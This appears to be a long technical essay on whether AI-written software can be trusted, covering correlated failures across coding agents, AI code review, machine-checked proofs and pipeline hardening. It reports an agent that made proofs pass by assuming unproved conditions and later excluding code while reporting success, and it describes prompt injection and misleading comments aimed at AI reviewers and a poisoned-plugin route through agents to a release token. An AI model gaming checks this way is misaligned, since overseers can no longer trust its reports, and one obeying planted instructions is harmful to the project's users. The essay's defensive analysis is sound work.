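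Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that 127 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities, so a shared campus doesn't explain the overlap.

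The shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does at the limited precision the programs used. Others tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking only for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also gives a straight line. The student with the most experience of this kind of software made several of the shared mistakes.

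Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had already said that they tested only one problem and that voting might still be worthwhile. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report that groups of three of the students' programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But the groups varied widely, and some were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

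### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that if some inputs are harder than others, programs should fail together more often than they would by chance, even when their developers don't copy each other or share a teacher.

Imagine all the programs that people might write for a specification, and let θ(*x*) be the proportion of them that fail on input *x*. If two people write programs separately, both programs fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

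P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If failures were independent, the probability of a joint failure would equal the first term alone. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is very unlikely for any real program, so in practice joint failures are more common than they would be under independence.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that land on tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If somebody picks the condition at random and tosses both, each coin lands on tails half the time. But both land on tails together 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

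The gap is small because the two conditions are so similar. In software it can be much larger. Suppose half of all programs fail on each hard input, one input in a thousand is hard, and no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 2,000 on average. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in four million, but they actually do so on one in 4,000.

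Voting doesn't help with that hard input, because a group of three has a 50% chance of containing at least two programs that get it wrong. If 60% of programs failed on it, voting would raise the failure rate, and adding more programs would raise it further. Even milder differences in difficulty make voting considerably less effective. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, five programs would be enough to bring the failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but 17 are needed when coincident failures are taken into account.

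Programs may fail together less often if teams deliberately use different methods to write them. Littlewood and Miller (1989) consider this case in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. If inputs that are hard with one method tended to be easy with another, the programs would fail together even less often than if their failures were independent. For AI-written code, this benefit would depend on whether switching to another model changes which inputs are hard.

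### The 1986 experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with agents in place of the students. They used five coding agents (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 models between them, and three languages (Pascal, Python and Rust). Each of the 69 resulting configurations was asked to write one program from the original specification. Forty-eight produced programs that passed the 200 acceptance tests, and most of the other 21 never produced a usable program.

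On the same million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs made no mistakes, while the worst failed 10,469 times. The table counts the inputs on which two or more programs failed.

| Programs | Number | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | 115 | 429 |
| Python | 18 | 24 | 419 |
| Rust | 17 | 5 | 419 |
| Pascal | 13 | 3 | 419 |

The figures for all 48 programs make the agents look more independent than they were. About 85 of the 115 expected coincidences come from the worst program, which failed so often that its failures would have overlapped with others by chance. The rows for Rust and Pascal show the problem more clearly. The 419 inputs must be nearly the same in each language, since only 429 inputs caused two or more programs to fail.

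Most of these failures come from one geometry mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle through all three points, but when the points form a long, thin triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared errors to weaknesses in the specification, but the circle mistake looks more like a shortcut that many models have learned. Their explanation better fits another group of failures, in which programs written by a Gemini model measured an angle in a different but equally reasonable way and got different answers in borderline cases.

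Writing the programs in different languages did little to prevent shared failures. In 146 pairs of programs in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and 81 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Using different agents helped somewhat. Among pairs from different agents, 55% failed on exactly the same inputs and 32% showed no tendency to fail together. Among pairs from the same agent, the figures were 65% and 12%. These percentages are rough because they come from only 21 programs. It's also unclear how much of the difference came from the model and how much from the harness, since four of the five agents ran only their own vendor's models.

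### What the vote was worth

Ron and colleagues then tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and counted a failure whenever at least two of the three were wrong.

| | One program | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Mean failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

Voting cut the mean failure rate by about two thirds, from 387 to 131 per million inputs. With *p* at 387 in a million, the formula for three independent programs gives 0.45 failures per million inputs, or about 0.3 using each program's own failure rate. The observed rate is at least 290 times as high.

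The mean is also a little misleading, because hardly any group failed 131 times. More than two thirds never failed, and the rest failed about 416 times on average. This is roughly what one would expect if 18 programs shared the circle mistake, because about 31% of groups would include at least two of them, and in those groups the wrong answer would win the vote. The experiment had 18 programs with between 100 and 1,000 failures.

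Voting worked much better against mistakes that only one program made. The worst program accounted for more than half of all failures, and in a group of three the other two normally outvoted it. Simply leaving it out would have reduced the mean number of failures per program from 387 to about 173, but nobody could have known to do so because it had passed the same 200 tests as the others.

Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Their results support this for someone who has to pick programs without knowing which are good. Anyone who did know could have done better by choosing Codex, because none of its 11 accepted programs failed.

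### Twelve models and 224 problems

A single specification that invites one particular mistake could give an unusual result. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They gave twelve models 224 programming contest problems, in five languages and with three prompt styles. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 more tests per problem, including many extreme cases such as the largest allowed input.

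They counted a program, or a group that voted, as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. The improvement was 43% of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently for groups of three, and 44% for groups of five.

The next table shows the same measure for groups whose programs had something in common and for groups that mixed it.

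| What the group shared or mixed | Three programs, shared | Three programs, mixed | Five programs, shared | Five programs, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Asking one model for several programs is therefore a poor substitute for using several models. Telling a model to be creative, as in one of the three prompts, doesn't help much either.

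The gain also depends on which models are combined. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least similar failures of any pair, and combining them achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three programs and 0.69 with five. Groups of five programs from two weak models, Ministral 3 and Qwen 2.5 Coder, did slightly worse on average than their individual members. No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98 alone and 0.97 in its best pairing, with GPT-4.1-mini.

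Counting joint failures may even understate how much the programs have in common. Nogueira and colleagues examined roughly 650 faulty programs and found that different-looking failures often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how its contents were arranged.

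The study left out the largest models, and several of those it included were already old in 2026. It also used only problems that were neither too easy nor too hard, so its reliability figures are a poor guide to ordinary programming. Contest problems have precise specifications with a single right answer. Nogueira and colleagues think this makes models more likely to fail independently on them than on real projects, where specifications are more ambiguous and several models could misread them in the same way.

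It's unclear whether better models will fail more independently. In this study, the stronger models had more distinctive failures, perhaps because they avoided the simple errors that weaker ones shared. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite, mainly on multiple-choice questions, where more accurate models were more likely to agree on a wrong answer. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture also made more similar errors.

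*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts a number on what such agreement costs. Nine AI judges labelled 1,000 or so pieces of text, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. Independence would predict fewer than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would equal at most about 2.6 independent votes. The task involved classifying text, so the exact figure may not apply to judges that check code.

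### Two checks with the same wrong list

Programs can also agree on a wrong answer because they rely on the same wrong information. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a case from a project that compared two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit. One result was the number of objects that one catalogue listed as still in orbit and the other did not.

The project calculated this number in two very different ways. A Python program counted objects directly from the source files, while a separate set of queries searched a database of more than two million facts. The software was designed not to finish if any of seven results differed between the two methods. All seven matched, and both methods counted 932 such objects, but the correct number was about 220.

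Both methods had imported the same list of status codes from another file. The list named the codes that meant an object was gone, and the software treated every other code as "still in orbit". But some of those other codes only marked the end of one stage of a flight. For the Gemini 8 spacecraft, one catalogue's record ended when it docked with another vehicle, while the other catalogue recorded its landing. Both were right, but the project counted them as contradicting each other. (Rovai's first correction, to 261, was also wrong, because it misread the codes for explosions and collisions.)

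People had written this software, so Rovai tested whether AI would have done better. He gave three Claude models the faulty code and had them write a second program to calculate the number, 75 times in all. Of the 75 new programs, 72 also returned 932. Asking for an independent method made no difference, and forbidding shared code made very little difference. Even when the prompt included the catalogue's own definitions of the codes, 29 of 30 programs repeated the error. Only one of the 75 would have exposed the error, by stopping to list the codes that nobody had classified.

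The experiment involved one mistake and three models from the same developer, none of which could look anything up, so it doesn't show how often models in general would repeat an error like this. But the error was in the material the models received, and a model from another company would have received it too. Two security scanners that use different models could have the same problem if they looked up flaws in the same incomplete database.

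### Different mistakes and different attackers

Two checkers can be independent because they don't make the same mistakes, or because the same attacker can't compromise both. The experiments in this section measured only whether checkers make the same mistakes.

Making different mistakes doesn't guarantee independence from an attacker, or vice versa. Agents from two vendors might have no programming weaknesses in common, yet both load the same malicious plugin. Two organisations might run identical copies of a model on separate systems. The copies would make the same mistakes, but passwords stolen from one organisation wouldn't give access to the other. Diverse double-compiling mainly needs independence from the attacker.

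Random tests are also a poor guide to failures under attack, because an attacker can choose the input. The circle mistake affected only about 419 of a million random inputs, but an attacker who knew about it could supply a long, thin triangle every time, and a group with two affected programs would always fail. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the attacker looks for the input with the highest difficulty, θ, rather than one of average difficulty.

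Using several vendors leaves a surprising number of things in common.

| Possibly shared | How it spreads a mistake | How an attacker could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Every agent misreads the same unclear sentence | Anyone who can edit it can give every agent the same harmful requirement |
| Training data | Models learn the same wrong shortcut | Poisoned web pages may reach several developers |
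| Underlying model | Products built on it keep its habits | A backdoor may survive in each product |
| Packages | Every program inherits the same bug | One malicious release can run beside every agent |
| Plugins and tool servers | Every agent receives the same wrong result | One altered plugin can give commands to every agent |
| Gateway to several companies' models | One bad setting affects every model | Its controller may be able to read requests and alter replies |
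| Retrieved text | Every agent relies on the same outdated page | One planted instruction reaches every agent |

Ron and colleagues acknowledge that the specification, the training data and overlapping model families were shared influences in their experiment. The other rows are inferences from how people build and use agents. But the attack on LiteLLM, which is itself such a gateway, and the Plugin4Shell flaw in four vendors' agents make these inferences plausible.

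Using different models probably helps more against planted instructions, which one of the models may refuse, than against malicious packages, which run regardless.

### Three checkers and one shared cause

A simple calculation shows how much a shared weakness can matter. Suppose a malicious change can reach users only if an attacker compromises all three of a project's checkers, and each has a 5% chance of being compromised. If the three are independent, the chance that all fail together is:

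0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000

If all three use the same plugin, and there is a 1% chance that an attacker controls it, the chance that all three fail together is at least 1%. That is 80 times the first estimate, even though each checker's risk is still 5%, about a fifth of which comes from the plugin.

| Arrangement, with a 5% risk for each checker | Chance that all fail together |
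|---|---|
| Three checkers, nothing shared | 1 in 8,000 |
| Three checkers, 1% risk from a shared cause | About 1 in 100 |
| Ten checkers, 1% risk from a shared cause | About 1 in 100 |
| Three checkers, 0.1% risk from a shared cause | About 1 in 900 |

Going from three checkers to ten barely improves safety here, while making the plugin ten times safer makes the whole arrangement about nine times safer. The same problem occurs in hardware. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a system designed to survive the loss of one.

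The shared plugin would matter less under a majority vote, where two compromised checkers are enough. It would roughly double the risk, from about 1 in 140 to 1 in 70, because three independent checkers would already be much weaker protection.

The 5% and 1% are illustrations. Nobody has good estimates of the real figures, and they are hard to get by testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence between programs when failures have to be extremely rare. Attacks are even harder to measure, because attackers change their methods when a defence works.

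Supporters of N-version programming are right that diversity helps. In every controlled experiment known to Littlewood and colleagues in 2001, groups of different programs were more reliable on average than single ones, and the same was true in the 2026 experiments. The benefit may extend to AI reviewers, since *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found that two reviews by different models caught 57% of planted errors, against 43% for two by the same model. But critics are right that diversity helps by less than multiplying the failure probabilities suggests, so two programs that each fail once in a thousand inputs can't simply be advertised as a system that fails once in a million.

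## Can AI review or a machine-checked proof replace trust in the author?

A machine-checked proof can replace trust in a program's author, but only for properties that somebody has stated precisely. AI review can look for almost any kind of problem, but in 2026 tests it let through too many bad changes to replace that trust.

### The case for leaving review to agents

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should take over nearly all code review from people. Teams review code to find defects, keep the style consistent, spread knowledge and keep everyone aware of changes. Monperrus thinks agents can now do all four more cheaply. A person typically reads only the changed lines, while an agent can also read the rest of the repository and its history, run the tests and try out a fix. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review,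 and a change often waits more than a day for a response.

Monperrus also argues that human review is less useful than people think. He cites a study of Microsoft's practice, which concluded that reviews "do not find bugs", at least not deep errors of logic. When an agent submits hundreds of plausible lines, a reviewer is tempted to approve them because they look right and the tests pass. Agents also write changes faster than people can read them, so the queue grows and reviews become more hurried. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible.

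This position paper reports no new experiments. Its main evidence is that the share of issues AI systems could resolve on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. That is good evidence that agents can write fixes, but reviewing requires a different skill, which is noticing when a fix that looks right is wrong.

One objection to AI review is that a model may overlook the same flaws it tends to write. Monperrus suggests leaving the final security check to specialised models and requiring several reviewers based on different models to agree. Mixing models helps, but less than it would if they failed independently. Another objection is that the author of a change can use prompt injection against the reviewer. Monperrus concedes that nobody has a complete defence against this and that human reviewers don't have the weakness, and asks organisations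 to treat it as a serious threat. That is a large concession for a project worried about compromised agents, since a compromised agent is the kind of author that might try this.

### How much AI reviewers miss

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 changes that agents had made to Django, a Python web framework. All 90 passed SWE-bench's tests, so the benchmark would have counted them as correct. After applying stricter tests and rechecking every case, the researchers classed 55 as wrong. The reviewers could read the whole repository and run code, and the researchers varied a setting that controls how much effort a model makes.

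| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong changes accepted (of 55) | Correct changes rejected (of 35) | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 | 2 | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 25 | 2 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 | 2 | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 | 3 | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 | 2 | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 | 4 | $0.008 |

Even the best reviewer accepted 45% of the wrong changes. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that has an AI review every change, so they had little reason to make the reviewers look bad. However, for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original bug report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so some of the approvals counted as errors were arguably reasonable.

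A reviewer like this is still useful as a filter. In a larger collection of Django changes that passed the ordinary tests, 83% were correct. With that mix, 91% of the changes that Opus accepted at high effort would be correct. Running the same review again probably adds little, since Opus reached the same verdict every time when it repeated 20 of its high-effort reviews.

The wrong changes in that experiment were honest mistakes. In *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), AI attackers deliberately hid exploitable bugs, and three AI reviewers caught 85% to 91% of 1,088 attacks.

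False alarms matter too, because malicious changes are rare. Opus rejected 2 of the 35 correct changes, or about 6%. Suppose one change in 1,000 is malicious and a reviewer with that false-alarm rate catches every one. Maintainers would still have to investigate about 57 innocent changes for each malicious one. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) cites earlier work in which models recognised threats but raised a great many false alarms. Vulnerability scans can have the same problem. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in the download tool curl in May 2026, but after review the maintainers confirmed only one.

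The most direct comparison of AI and human review concerns agents' instruction files, such as the rules files that an attacker tried to replace at ambient-code. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) looked at 139 cases in which a person and an AI had reviewed the same AI-written file. In 109 of them, the person raised a concern that the AI had missed. In a separate test, three coding agents reviewed 446 changes on which people had raised 1,912 concerns. The best agent raised 3.9% of those concerns and the worst 1.3%.

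These figures understate how well the agents reviewed, because the scoring was strict and gave no credit for valid concerns that only an AI raised. Instruction files also have no tests to run, so agents may do better on ordinary code. But people and AI did seem to look for different things. About 19% of the AI comments were about formatting, compared with 3% of the human ones, and 5% of the AI comments pointed out something missing, compared with 25% of the human ones. This is a fairly good reason to keep people involved in deciding whether a rule or feature should exist. Keeping them involved doesn't solve Monperrus's problem that people can't carefully read everything agents write.

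### Why the author's explanation makes a review less independent

A change usually comes with comments, a description and perhaps a report of what the author has already checked. If the author misunderstood the task, the explanation will probably repeat the misunderstanding. A malicious author can write whatever sounds most reassuring. A reviewer who relies on the explanation is therefore partly relying on the author's judgement, much as SICA's security reviewer did when it first accepted that passing the benchmark mattered most.

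In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) showed eight models the same code with different information around it, and every model's verdicts shifted. The average shift between reassuring and alarming versions was 33.2% for the wording of the task, 23.5% for an earlier verdict on the code and 18.4% for a description of the author. Alarming information led the models to flag more code, both vulnerable and safe, but didn't make them better at security. They often couldn't identify the actual flaw.

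Models are particularly bad at questioning claims that code is safe. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave models C and C++ functions along with notes from an analysis tool, some of which were false. A false assurance that a necessary safety check was present lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. A false warning that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models looked for the check and found it. The notes came from a tool, but an author can make the same kind of claim in a code comment.

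Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. Checking each note against the code in a separate request, then showing the reviewer which notes were false, worked better. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, though a second model's gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance. Liu and Gao also cite the ALIBI study, in which hiding the comments from the reviewer worked better than telling it to distrust them. Another study they cite found that hostile comments had no significant effect on leading models, so the size of the problem probably depends on the model and the comment.

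A reviewer who sees only code may not know what the code is supposed to do. The reviewer can learn this from the original bug report or requirements, provided that whoever wrote the change didn't also write them. Shen and colleagues showed their reviewers the bug report but none of the messages from the agent that wrote the change. The reviewers' high miss rates show that independence from the author's account isn't enough for a good review.

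Tests can also reflect the author's assumptions. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) warns that an agent that writes both a program and its tests can make the same mistake in both, so the tests still pass. Tests are stronger evidence if someone else writes them or if they compare the program with an independent implementation.

### Evidence that a small program can check

Finding an answer is often much harder than checking it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can quickly confirm that 83 and 97 do, no matter who suggested them.

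Proof checking applies this to software. The author, who may be a person or an AI, supplies a program and a proof that it meets a specification. A small deterministic program then checks the proof. Here is an example for a program that returns the larger of two whole numbers, *a* and *b*, neither of them negative:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Specification | For every *a* and *b*, the result is at least *a*, at least *b*, and equal to one of them |
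| Program | If *a* ≤ *b*, return *b*; otherwise return *a* |
| Proof when *a* ≤ *b* | The result is *b*. It is at least *a* by assumption, at least *b* because every number is at least itself, and equal to *b* |
| Proof otherwise | The result is *a*. It is at least *a*, at least *b* because *b* < *a*, and equal to *a* |
| Check | The two cases cover every possibility, and every step follows an allowed rule |

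Suppose a compromised agent adds a backdoor that makes the program return 0 whenever *a* is 48,151. The proof would then have to show that 0 is at least 48,151. No rule allows that step, so the checker rejects the proof. A proof has to cover every number, whereas a million random tests might never include 48,151.

The specification has to be complete, though. Without its last condition, a program that returned *a* + *b* would also pass, because the sum is at least as large as either number.

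### Three ways to use checkable evidence

In *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, the author sends the program with a proof that it obeys a safety policy the recipient has chosen, such as never reading outside its own memory. Before running the program, the recipient's computer works out from the code what must be true for the policy to hold, then checks that the proof establishes it. If an attacker alters the program or the proof in transit, the result will either fail the check or still obey the policy.

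Researchers have recently applied this approach to eBPF, a Linux feature that lets users load small programs into the core of the operating system. Linux first checks that these programs are safe, but its checker is imprecise and rejects some safe programs because it can't prove they are safe. The eBPF Certificate Framework lets an untrusted program supply the missing proof. In *Keel*, Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) found 13 bugs in the framework's proof checker and showed that forged proofs could make Linux accept arbitrary unsafe programs. They wrote a replacement that is 1.3 times as fast and proved that it accepts only valid proofs.

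In *translation validation*, which Amir Pnueli and colleagues proposed in 1998, a separate tool tries to prove after each compilation that the output does the same thing as the source. In principle this would catch Thompson's `login` backdoor, since no valid proof could show that a program with a second password matches source code without one. Unlike diverse double-compiling, it doesn't need a second compiler or identical output files.

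However, proving that two programs are equivalent is hard, so a validator will sometimes flag a correct compilation. The validator must also be free of tampering. If the suspect compiler built it, the compiler could have added a rule that approves the compiler's own output.

Proof assistants such as Lean are more general and work for both mathematics and software. The author can use any tool to find a proof, including an AI, and nobody has to trust that tool. The author must write the complete proof in a formal language, and a small program called the *kernel* checks every step. In Lean, a theorem is a type and its proof is an expression, so the kernel only has to confirm that the expression has the right type, much as a compiler checks that a program doesn't add a number to a word.

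This works even for proofs that few people could follow. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) describes how people checked the recent AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Two tools compared the theorem with a separate statement of the hypothesis to confirm that the AI had proved the right thing. Lean's kernel and several others then checked the proof. One of them, nanoda, checked about 1.48 million definitions and theorems and found no errors.

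The people who checked the proof still relied on a small software supply chain. In the audit the paper describes, Lean came from the official installer, and the compiled files of the standard mathematical library came from an official cache.

### Verified software written by AI

Verification used to take too much work for most software because experts had to write the proofs by hand. AI has greatly reduced that work. Philipp supervised agents running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as they wrote and verified encryption code, secure connection protocols and a messaging client. The collection, including a hash map that people had written, has 77,700 lines of code and 49,280 separate conditions that a prover checked. One encryption scheme took about six hours of supervision, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer to write and verify a similar version. This is a single comparison, so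 the ratio is only a rough guide.

For most of the collection, the proofs only rule out errors such as reading outside an array. For a few simpler components, including the AES cipher, they show that the program computes the right result, but none proves that a whole protocol is secure.

Agents do best when someone else has already stated what to prove. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 proved all 4,257 theorems in the core of Iris, a system for reasoning about programs that share memory, and all 217 in a set about Rust's standard libraries. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) reports machine-checked proofs for more than thirty algorithms, with a person reviewing what the agent set out to prove. Whole projects are harder, and agents fully completed a verified repository in 82 of 344 runs in *Vero* (2026).

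Another project used an AI to rewrite zlib, a very common compression library, in Lean. Lean (2026) reports that the new version passed the library's test suite and that the AI proved it correct. The main theorem states that compressing data and then decompressing it gives back the original, up to a stated size limit. Two programs that left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so the test suite and the project's other proofs matter too.

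kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the rewritten library with a Claude agent. The author first removed the theorems and documentation, so the agent wouldn't give up early because it believed the code was correct. In about 106 million automated tests, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. It also found a way to crash the part of the library that opens archive files, which nobody had verified.

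### What still has to be trusted

The specification is the hardest part to check, because only people can decide whether it matches what they want. In Philipp's project, an agent wrote code for SSH, a protocol for logging in to other computers, and swapped two values in the formula for the encryption keys. Every proof passed because no specification covered the formula. The mistake was discovered when the program tried to communicate with OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

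An agent may also get a proof to pass by weakening what has to be proved. When Philipp's agent couldn't prove some conditions, it had the prover assume them and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent began excluding code from the proof. A checker therefore has to report everything a proof assumes or leaves out, and somebody has to read that report.

A proof about source code also doesn't cover mistakes the compiler makes later. Philipp's programs went through an ordinary, unverified compiler, so a compiler bug or a Thompson-style backdoor could make the compiled programs violate the proven properties. Proof checking can itself depend on a compiler, because Lean has an optional shortcut that runs compiled code instead of working through every step in the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used this shortcut to "prove" the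 theorem in a few lines, by exploiting a text function whose compiled version gave a different answer from its logical definition. Lean's list of assumptions showed that the proof had used the shortcut.

Users also have to install the same program that was verified, and a reproducible build can help confirm that they did. A proof about the program's code would not have covered the install script in the malicious Cline release.

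Every check also depends on a processor and an operating system that work correctly. Proofs can miss physical effects too. A correct encryption program may reveal its key through small differences in how long it takes to run. Philipp tested for this separately because the proofs couldn't detect it.

### Bugs in the kernel

A kernel is much smaller than the programs it checks, but it can still have bugs. The most serious is a *soundness bug*, which lets the kernel accept a proof of something false. Since anything follows from a contradiction, an attacker could use such a bug to prove any statement, including that a malicious program is safe.

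AI tools helped find several soundness bugs in Lean in 2026. Patrick Hulin discovered one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean released a fix on 22 July (Lean, 2026). An attacker could exploit the bug only by running code in the same process as the kernel, and anyone able to do that already had easier ways to cheat.

According to Lean (2026), a bug that emerged a few days later was worse because it also affected the recommended procedure for checking proofs from untrusted authors. Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. A week-old version of nanoda accepted it too, according to the Lean developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The two kernels had unrelated bugs, and the proof exploited both. The developers had a fix ready an hour after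 receiving the report.

This is evidence both for and against relying on several kernels. Nanoda didn't have the official kernel's bug, so an attacker needed two separate flaws, and an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. But one AI-assisted proof still got past two independently written kernels. Kumar thought it was a coincidence that both bugs came up at about the same time, though he couldn't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda bug report.

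A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* explains that its developers derived it directly from that kernel, so it isn't really independent. But they are also trying to prove that lean4lean works correctly, and in the process they found and fixed a soundness bug, as Carneiro reports in *Lean4Lean*.

The version of Lean released in August fixed several more soundness bugs. Lean (2026) notes that one of the newly fixed bugs had also affected the recommended procedure, unless users added an external checker such as nanoda. Another bug remained even in that version. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* explains that running the proof through the official kernel a second time repeated the error, while kernels that constructed the relevant rule independently rejected the proof. (Rebuilding Thompson's compiler with itself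 failed for a similar reason.)

People have since written many more kernels. In late November 2026, Lean Kernel Arena listed 36 entries, including one in COBOL and one in the typesetting language TeX, though some were variants of the same program. Nine entries wrongly accepted at least one of 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97, but several of those tests come from known bugs, so a perfect score is weaker evidence about undiscovered ones. Extra kernels also can't detect a bad specification, because they all check the proof against the same one.

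## How should a pipeline be arranged so that one compromised agent does not reach a release?

Agents that read text from strangers should have no way to reach the publishing credentials, and no single person, agent or machine should be able to put code into a release alone. Most of the measures that achieve this are old and take fairly little effort. Careful review of the source code takes much more, but it is hard to skip if a compromised model might be writing that code.

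### A project with five automated helpers

Suppose eight maintainers look after a popular library on GitHub. They have set up five automated helpers in the quickest way:

- A triage agent reads every new issue and passes the promising ones to the coding agent.
- The coding agent writes a fix and opens a pull request.
- An AI reviewer reads every pull request, including those from strangers, and can approve them.
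- A scanner looks for known vulnerabilities. It runs inside the release job, which always downloads its latest version.
- The release job builds the library from the main branch and publishes it with a long-lived token.

All three agents can run commands. They share one bot account, which can change the main branch, and their jobs share a cache with the release job.

It is quicker to work backwards from the token than to follow every issue and pull request forwards, because the agents read one another's output. An attacker's code has to get into the release job, which takes in code from only four places: the cache, the main branch, the scanner and the library's dependencies. The main branch can change in two ways, so there are five routes.

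| Route | How a stranger's text or code reaches the token |
|---|---|
| Cache | An issue or pull request gets an agent to run a command that alters a cached file, which the release job later restores |
| Bot account | An issue or pull request gets an agent to push a change straight to the main branch |
| Merged change | The AI reviewer approves a stranger's pull request, or one that the coding agent wrote after reading a malicious issue |
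| Scanner | Attackers publish a malicious version, and the next release job downloads it |
| Dependency | Attackers do the same with a package that the library uses |

A maintainer who runs a coding agent on a laptop that also holds a publishing token adds a sixth route.

### Keeping the credential away from other people's code

The release job currently runs the scanner and the dependencies' code with access to the publishing token. The maintainers can split it into three jobs. The scan and build jobs have no credentials, and the upload job publishes the finished artifact without running any of the project's code. With trusted publishing, the upload job can use a credential that expires within minutes, so the maintainers can delete the old token.

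Short-lived credentials are not enough without the split, because malicious code running in the job can still steal one, as it did at TanStack. A short lifetime mainly limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, which would have helped at Cline and Trivy. The arrangement takes some setting up, and the project relies more on GitHub and the registry to identify the right job.

Malicious code in the cache could still alter the artifact during the build. Khan advises projects not to use caches in jobs that can publish, because a sound release matters more than saving a few minutes. The same advice applies to a job that builds the artifact for publication. Willison (2026) notes that Cline's triage and release jobs stored their dependencies under the same cache name. But using different names would not have isolated the jobs from each other, because any job with access to the cache can write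 to it under any name.

### Agents that can only read

The bot account is easy to deal with by giving each agent its own account with only the permissions it needs. The triager can then add labels, and the coding agent can push to its own branches but never to the main one. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, also recommends preventing agents from changing their own privileges. Separate accounts help investigators too. The guide warns that the logs look legitimate when an attacker acts through a trusted agent with broad access.

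The triager should also lose its ability to run commands and edit files, which was another of Khan's recommendations to Cline. It could then no longer reproduce reported bugs. If the maintainers need bugs reproduced, they can run strangers' code on a disposable machine with no credentials, shared cache or network access.

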